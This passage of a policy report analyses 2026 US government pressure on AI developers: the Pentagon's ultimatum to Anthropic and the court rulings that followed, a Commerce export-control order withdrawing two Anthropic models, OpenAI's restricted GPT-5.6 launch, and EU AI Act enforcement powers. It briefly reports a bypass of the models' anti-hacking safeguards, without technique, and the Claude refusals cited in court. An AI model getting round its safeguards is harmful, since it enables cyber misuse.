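In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it never did. The duty to report ended, but the section of the Act that authorized it remained in force, so the government still had the power to demand information from AI developers but was again not using it.

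Developers continued to publish safety information voluntarily, but with gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies were publishing such documents before Biden's order, so the order does not explain the practice. Commercial pressure could explain the gaps as well as the order's repeal does.

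These documents are also a poor substitute for the information the government had demanded. A company could publish a long report on a finished model without revealing how well it guarded the weights or what it planned to train next. It is not publicly known whether any developer kept giving officials that information after January 2025. The reporting duty is therefore weak evidence about whether compulsion made developers disclose more.

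### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon worked under these limits for some time without calling them a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's account of the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

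In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered his department to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

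Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

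Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The government never invoked the Act. Trump warned that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, but he did not name a law.

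### What the Act could have compelled

Hegseth had not said exactly what an order would require. Writing the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on whether the government wanted to use the existing Claude under different contract terms or wanted a different version of Claude.

| Possible demand | Argument for the government | Argument for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster access to Claude on existing terms | Priority orders clearly cover this | None of any strength |
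| Claude without the contractual limits | The model stays the same, and the Act lets the president set conditions | Anthropic sells no such service, and suppliers can normally refuse buyers who reject their usual terms |
| Claude retrained without its safety training | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This would be a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand |

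Rozenshtein thought the government most likely wanted the contractual limits removed, and he judged that the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favoured the government on that demand. Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 study of existing federal powers over AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Both expected Anthropic, if it fought an order, to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his February analysis gave the government's arguments considerable weight.

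An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend. Courts have become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under unclear statutes. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove the model's safety training would compel the company to express values it rejected. No court has settled that question.

Facts that emerged in the litigation help the government's case on the contractual limits. Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically, and once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see how it was used or switch it off. The Pentagon therefore already had a working copy, and an order to drop the limits would mainly have given it permission to use that copy in new ways. That looks more like a change in terms than a new product.

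### Two threats that contradicted each other

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both a supply chain designation and an order under the Defense Production Act in the same meeting, for the same refusal. A designation keeps a company's product out of government systems because somebody might sabotage it, while an order brings the product in because the country needs it for its defence.

A government can need a product from a company it distrusts. But if Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, forcing the company to supply it for military operations would have increased the danger.

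The threats also differed in whether they would have let Anthropic stop supplying the Pentagon. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An order under the Act would have prevented Anthropic from leaving, while the designation and Hegseth's added ban on dealing with military contractors would have let it leave at a much greater financial loss. Losing the Pentagon agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

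Hegseth made the threat of an order under the Act less credible by saying he had many other suppliers. If another company could do the work, the government would gain less from compelling Anthropic and would have more trouble persuading a judge that national defence required it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The government may have dropped the threat to use the Act and kept the designation because it had a replacement.

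The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, but the threat still hurt its position in court. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, cited it as evidence that officials did not believe their own claim that the company was dangerous. When officials threaten to use several powers, the ones they leave unused may undermine their case for the one they choose.

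### Why Anthropic refused

Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic refused, even though it had good reason to take the threat seriously. A cabinet secretary had set a public deadline, and his department could stop buying Claude at any time.

Under the compliance condition, Anthropic's refusal has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have thought that giving in would harm it more than the punishment would. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it might also have lost staff and customers by breaking a public promise. Or it may have expected judges to block most of the punishment, which would have reduced its expected loss from refusing.

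A third explanation is that compliance might not have protected Anthropic. The condition c ≤ qL assumes that a firm that complies is safe from punishment. If officials might punish it anyway, complying only lowers the risk. Suppose punishment would cost a firm $1 billion, and the chance of punishment is 90% if it refuses and 60% if it complies. Complying then reduces its expected loss by $300 million, compared with $900 million if compliance made it safe.

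The government gave some support to this explanation in court when it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. Anthropic did not have that filing in February, so it may have refused for other reasons. Officials who later want other firms to comply would still benefit from making clear that compliance will end the dispute.

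### The California judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon had made the designation under section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system or secretly add an unwanted function to it.

Lin found that openly arguing over contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had no specific reason to think Anthropic planned any. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and relied partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that they were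 "very close" to a deal.

The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, including seriously considering milder measures. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

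Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

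| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the statute covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Main reason the judges saw for the punishment | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, it came after the punishment | Yes, it came promptly and Anthropic could then respond |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Exclusion upheld |

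The 2018 law does not require the supplier to be an adversary, which made the government's case easier. The majority also gave more weight to practical worries about Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority thought the refusals and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

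Lin had considered the same incidents less significant. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the military operation, but Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

The courts disagree most sharply about why officials acted. The memorandum's complaints about the press and the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth support Lin's account. In the government's favour, Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and officials punished it only after it refused the new terms. Its refusal and its criticism became public at about the same time, so the order of events cannot fully show which one motivated officials.

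The rulings do not conflict because they concern different measures. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The decision does not revive the president's government-wide ban or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic that is unrelated to their Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's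 appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

### What rival developers signed

By 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Rozenshtein noted that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. Since these companies agreed before the government punished Anthropic, the punishment cannot explain their decisions. Hegseth's January order had made the terms a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon, so a company that wanted the business had reason to accept them even without a threat.

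OpenAI's deal is harder to interpret because it came after the government had punished Anthropic. OpenAI may have feared the same treatment, or it may have seen a chance to replace a competitor. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place. If the safety layer did limit what the Pentagon could do, OpenAI negotiated terms close to those Anthropic had lost business for demanding.

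### Customers and chilled speech

The clearest effects on other companies were among Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. Defence contractors began to reconsider their use of Claude, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched its work for the FDA to a competitor's model. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. This happened in the four weeks before Lin suspended the measures, so these companies were responding to orders in force, as employers did with OSHA's vaccine standard.

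Lin also found that the measures would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, which the government did not dispute. She thought officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

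The legal test is how a reasonable person would react, so the finding does not measure how much anyone actually held back. The employees were speaking publicly, and the government pointed out that Anthropic had also kept speaking freely. Lin replied that her order of 26 March had been protecting the company, so its conduct after that date could not show what would have happened without the order.

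Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but no rival frontier developer filed one there under its own name. Fear could explain the companies' absence, but so could competition for Anthropic's customers.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. A contractor that can't tell which refusals might lead to exclusion may agree to demands that the Pentagon would never have enforced.

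## The export control order of June 2026 and what other developers did next

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did. In June, with almost no warning, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a new model at officials' request.

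### A licence requirement for one company

Export controls let a government decide what its companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers American controls on products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls cover technology as well as goods. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, this counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's home country.

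The bureau can impose a new restriction by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The power was therefore familiar to chip companies but unused for AI models.

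Officials can use this power much more easily than most of the others in this history. The FDA must offer a company a hearing before ordering a food recall, and winding up a large financial company requires votes by two boards.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had given agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

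Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. But another clause leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could still require a licence under export law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary review. Officials soon showed that they could act against a developer that took part in testing but refused a later request.

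### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

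Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a similar account.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

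Transformer argues that officials expected this and used export law to take the models off the market altogether. The official's explanation supports that view, because the official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, which would apply to American users as much as to foreign ones.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

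Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government disclosed no specific national security finding.

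Some observers suspected that the real motive for the order was the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But if Sacks is right, Anthropic was also the only developer that had refused to fix or withdraw a model. Other companies could therefore see the order as a reason to avoid quarrelling with the administration, or as a reason to agree when officials asked for changes to a powerful model.

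### Is using a model an export?

The legal case for the order was uncertain. Fable's users send text over the internet and get text back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. To restrict foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to treat this exchange as a "release" of technology, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "a considerable stretch". Commerce's export control bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

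Commerce could answer that access to a model can give away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

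The regulation that Commerce cited was also narrower than the order. It concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited the 2018 act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies, which it had never before used against an AI model on general sale.

Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government and called its legal authority plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would more easily justify controlling particular dangerous answers than banning all foreign use. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not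 cover it.

Anthropic got the controls lifted in 18 days by negotiating rather than suing. A lawsuit might not have been any faster, since a judge took 17 days to suspend the Pentagon's measures when Anthropic sued over them in March. But settling out of court left the government with a power that no judge had rejected. OSHA's emergency standards, by contrast, lost much of their force once judges had examined them. Commerce can still threaten a developer with another letter, and the developer can only guess how a judge would rule.

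### What Anthropic gave up

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly worse for users. Anthropic would probably not have accepted this drawback so soon without the order, because it regarded the behaviour the classifier blocks as routine defensive work.

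The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four commitments, saying it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic said these combined new proposals with existing work, and it had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The order therefore explains only part of the package, probably the extra access, staff and computing power.

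### What the withdrawal cost users

Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Legion, a legal technology company with offices in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said losing access had significantly harmed its business, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Legion argued that using a model is not an export, and that the models count as "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from government controls. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

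CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, pointed out that the order also cut off people who protect computer systems, and so hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. Sakana, a Japanese competitor, responded by advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair.

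These reactions may make the power less useful. If many foreign customers move to models that Washington can't switch off, withdrawing an American model will do less to keep dangerous abilities out of foreign hands. In the earlier model's terms, that would lower B, the benefit of invoking the power.

Another change, however, could make the threat of a similar order more credible. While the controls were in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users, it could obey such an order without cutting off Americans. The order would then do less damage at home, so officials would have less reason to hesitate.

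### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies instead of the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

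The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

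OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). They could have been important new safeguards or minor adjustments to the list of early customers.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | | Says it will let federal agencies assess models before release |
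| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Receives the order and withdraws both models | |
| 26 June | Restores Mythos 5 to some American organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Announces that Commerce has lifted the controls | |
| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 to the public | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and went without Fable for 19 days. OpenAI, which cooperated, therefore did not get its model to the public much faster than Anthropic, which refused. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product customers were already using, with no time to prepare them.

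### Was OpenAI afraid of an order?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the order against Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and says OpenAI certainly took note of it. He thinks the government now effectively licenses the most powerful models, because it decides what standards they must meet and when companies may release them.

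Perez instead attributes OpenAI's delay to voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed one with the government in August 2024, and by May 2026 officials had extended the arrangement to Microsoft, Google and xAI. If he is right, OpenAI was continuing a relationship with the government that was almost two years old.

OpenAI's own caution might also explain the delay. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* cites the government's request, but also says that OpenAI chose a phased release partly because tests cannot capture every way people might misuse such a capable model. Anthropic had made a similar choice with an earlier Mythos model in April without being ordered to.

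These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Fear of an order | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI's own caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should OpenAI start to cooperate? | After 12 June | Before 12 June | When its tests reveal a risk |
| What should it accept? | Most requests, including a delay | Testing before and after release | A staged release, even if nobody asks |
| What if a court rules that Commerce can't restrict access to models? | It cooperates less | No change | No change |

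The timing supports Perez on testing. On 5 June, a week before the order, OpenAI publicly promised to let federal agencies assess its models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of an order like Anthropic's can't explain why OpenAI began cooperating, because no such order had yet been issued.

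The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service, but access for testing does not oblige a company to delay a release. Altman also wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", which is unusually direct evidence of what a developer would have done otherwise. He had some reason to blame the government for disappointing his customers, but he was also about to need its goodwill, so he probably wouldn't have invented the earlier plan. His statement is also evidence against caution as the main reason for the delay.

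The request therefore very probably changed the release. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI agreed because it feared an order. According to The Information, Altman told his staff that a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. That reasoning makes most sense if he thought ignoring the request could lead to a longer delay, and he had just seen how the government could cause one. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman two days before the preview.

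Suppose a two-week delay would cost OpenAI $50 million and an order to withdraw a model after launch would cost it $500 million. OpenAI should agree to the delay if refusing would make such an order at least 10 percentage points more likely. In May, it might have thought the chance of an order was close to zero, but by late June it could reasonably have put the chance above 10%.

The closest comparison is with Anthropic itself. Officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model before any such order had been issued, and the government says Anthropic refused. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit a model, and it agreed. But the two companies also differed in other ways. OpenAI only had to postpone a launch, which is easier than withdrawing a product, and it was on better terms with the administration.

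The order probably made OpenAI more willing to accept the delay, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI would have refused without it. Companies may also cooperate because they want contracts or a say in the rules. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the voluntary system depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before launching Fable, so other companies could see that pre-release testing did not guarantee protection from an order. If fear of an order is driving their behaviour, they should be more willing to grant specific requests, including requests made after testing. HSF Kramer evidently considers another order a real possibility, since it has advised businesses that staying out of the voluntary system now carries significant risk and that negotiating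 may work better than suing.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its review framework on schedule and presented it to developers at the White House on 4 August. The companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The White House did not publish the framework.

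Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employee access would hinder a developer that wanted to use its newest model for its own research.

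The vague definitions may increase the framework's influence. A developer that can't tell whether its model is covered, or what would get it into trouble, may submit the model as a precaution. But vagueness also makes favouritism easy. Conner points out that officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without explaining why.

Secrecy may also help the government keep its reputation for toughness. If a developer privately refused a request under the framework and officials did nothing, other developers might never hear about it.

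Critics from different political camps have objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and says it seems likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's rules. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for records on the framework and received 132 pages in September, but readers could learn very little from them, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions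 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

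A power to make a developer withdraw its model does little once thousands of people have copies. Export rules have a similar gap because they exempt software that is already widely available. The government could still act before a developer publishes the weights, so a review before release would matter more for an open model than for a closed one.

The exemption also leaves some of the models that worry Washington most outside the framework. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish open models not far behind the best American models, and they have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. An American developer could in principle avoid the framework by publishing its weights too. But the leading closed developers sell access to their models, so they are unlikely to give away their main product just to get out of a 30-day review.

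### The releases that followed

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, Google has released Gemini 4 and Meta has released Muse Wonder. These releases could show whether the events of June had a lasting effect, but not from their launch dates alone. The executive order does not require developers or officials to announce a review, and a developer can submit a model while it finishes its own tests, so review need not delay the release.

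GPT-5.6 is unusual because Altman said publicly what OpenAI had planned. For the later models, comparable evidence would be an internal launch date that slipped after a meeting with officials, or a safeguard that a developer added because government testers asked for it. Without such evidence, a smooth launch could mean that officials had no objections, that the developer had already made the changes it expected them to request, or that it never submitted the model.

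Altman expected OpenAI's next model to go through the process, which he said in July would be "much smoother" because the company now understood what was involved. Anthropic's commitments would also cover a later model if it advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If both companies kept cooperating, the reason could be fear of another order, but it could also be habit or promises they had already made.

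Meta would be a more useful case because Perez does not list it among the companies with testing agreements. If it submitted Muse Wonder, such an agreement could not be the reason. But Meta did attend the August meeting, so it might have submitted the model because it had agreed to the new framework.

The best test would be a case where a developer openly released a covered model without review, or refused to delay one, and went unpunished. If companies stay in the system because they fear an order, others should then start to drop out.

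Developers may also have begun to worry about White House officials. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If developers think political staff can influence the centre's test results, they have reason to seek the White House's favour as well as to make their models safer.

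## The European Union's powers before and after August 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market using a power that Congress had not written for AI. The European Commission can withdraw models under a law written specifically for AI, but it has never done so. That law, the EU's AI Act, put duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers knew that nobody could fine them during that year for ignoring these duties.

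### From a letter to a recall

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Its mildest power is in Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission demand the technical documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow the Office to demand the model's weights and the same access that the developer's employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

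Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

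The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million, while the maximum fine under California's disclosure law is $1 million. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

These powers let the Commission impose increasingly severe sanctions or settle. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June came from a private negotiation with no comparable legal procedure.

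The procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also contain an emergency power. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. But it must first find evidence that the developer has probably broken the AI Act. The power therefore doesn't cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule, though the Commission might still be able to ask for its withdrawal under Article 93.

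### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to show developers how to meet their new duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to demonstrate it some other way.

About 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

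Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Article 101 supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. These benefits matter only to a company that thinks it might be investigated someday, so the signatures are some evidence that developers took the future power seriously.

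The signatures are weaker evidence if signing required few changes, as it probably did for the leading developers. In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the safety measures in a draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage does not prove that a company met the measure in full, but much of what was in the Code was already industry practice, or at least something companies said they did.

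Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quoted the company as saying it "supports AI safety". But xAI called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and its copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

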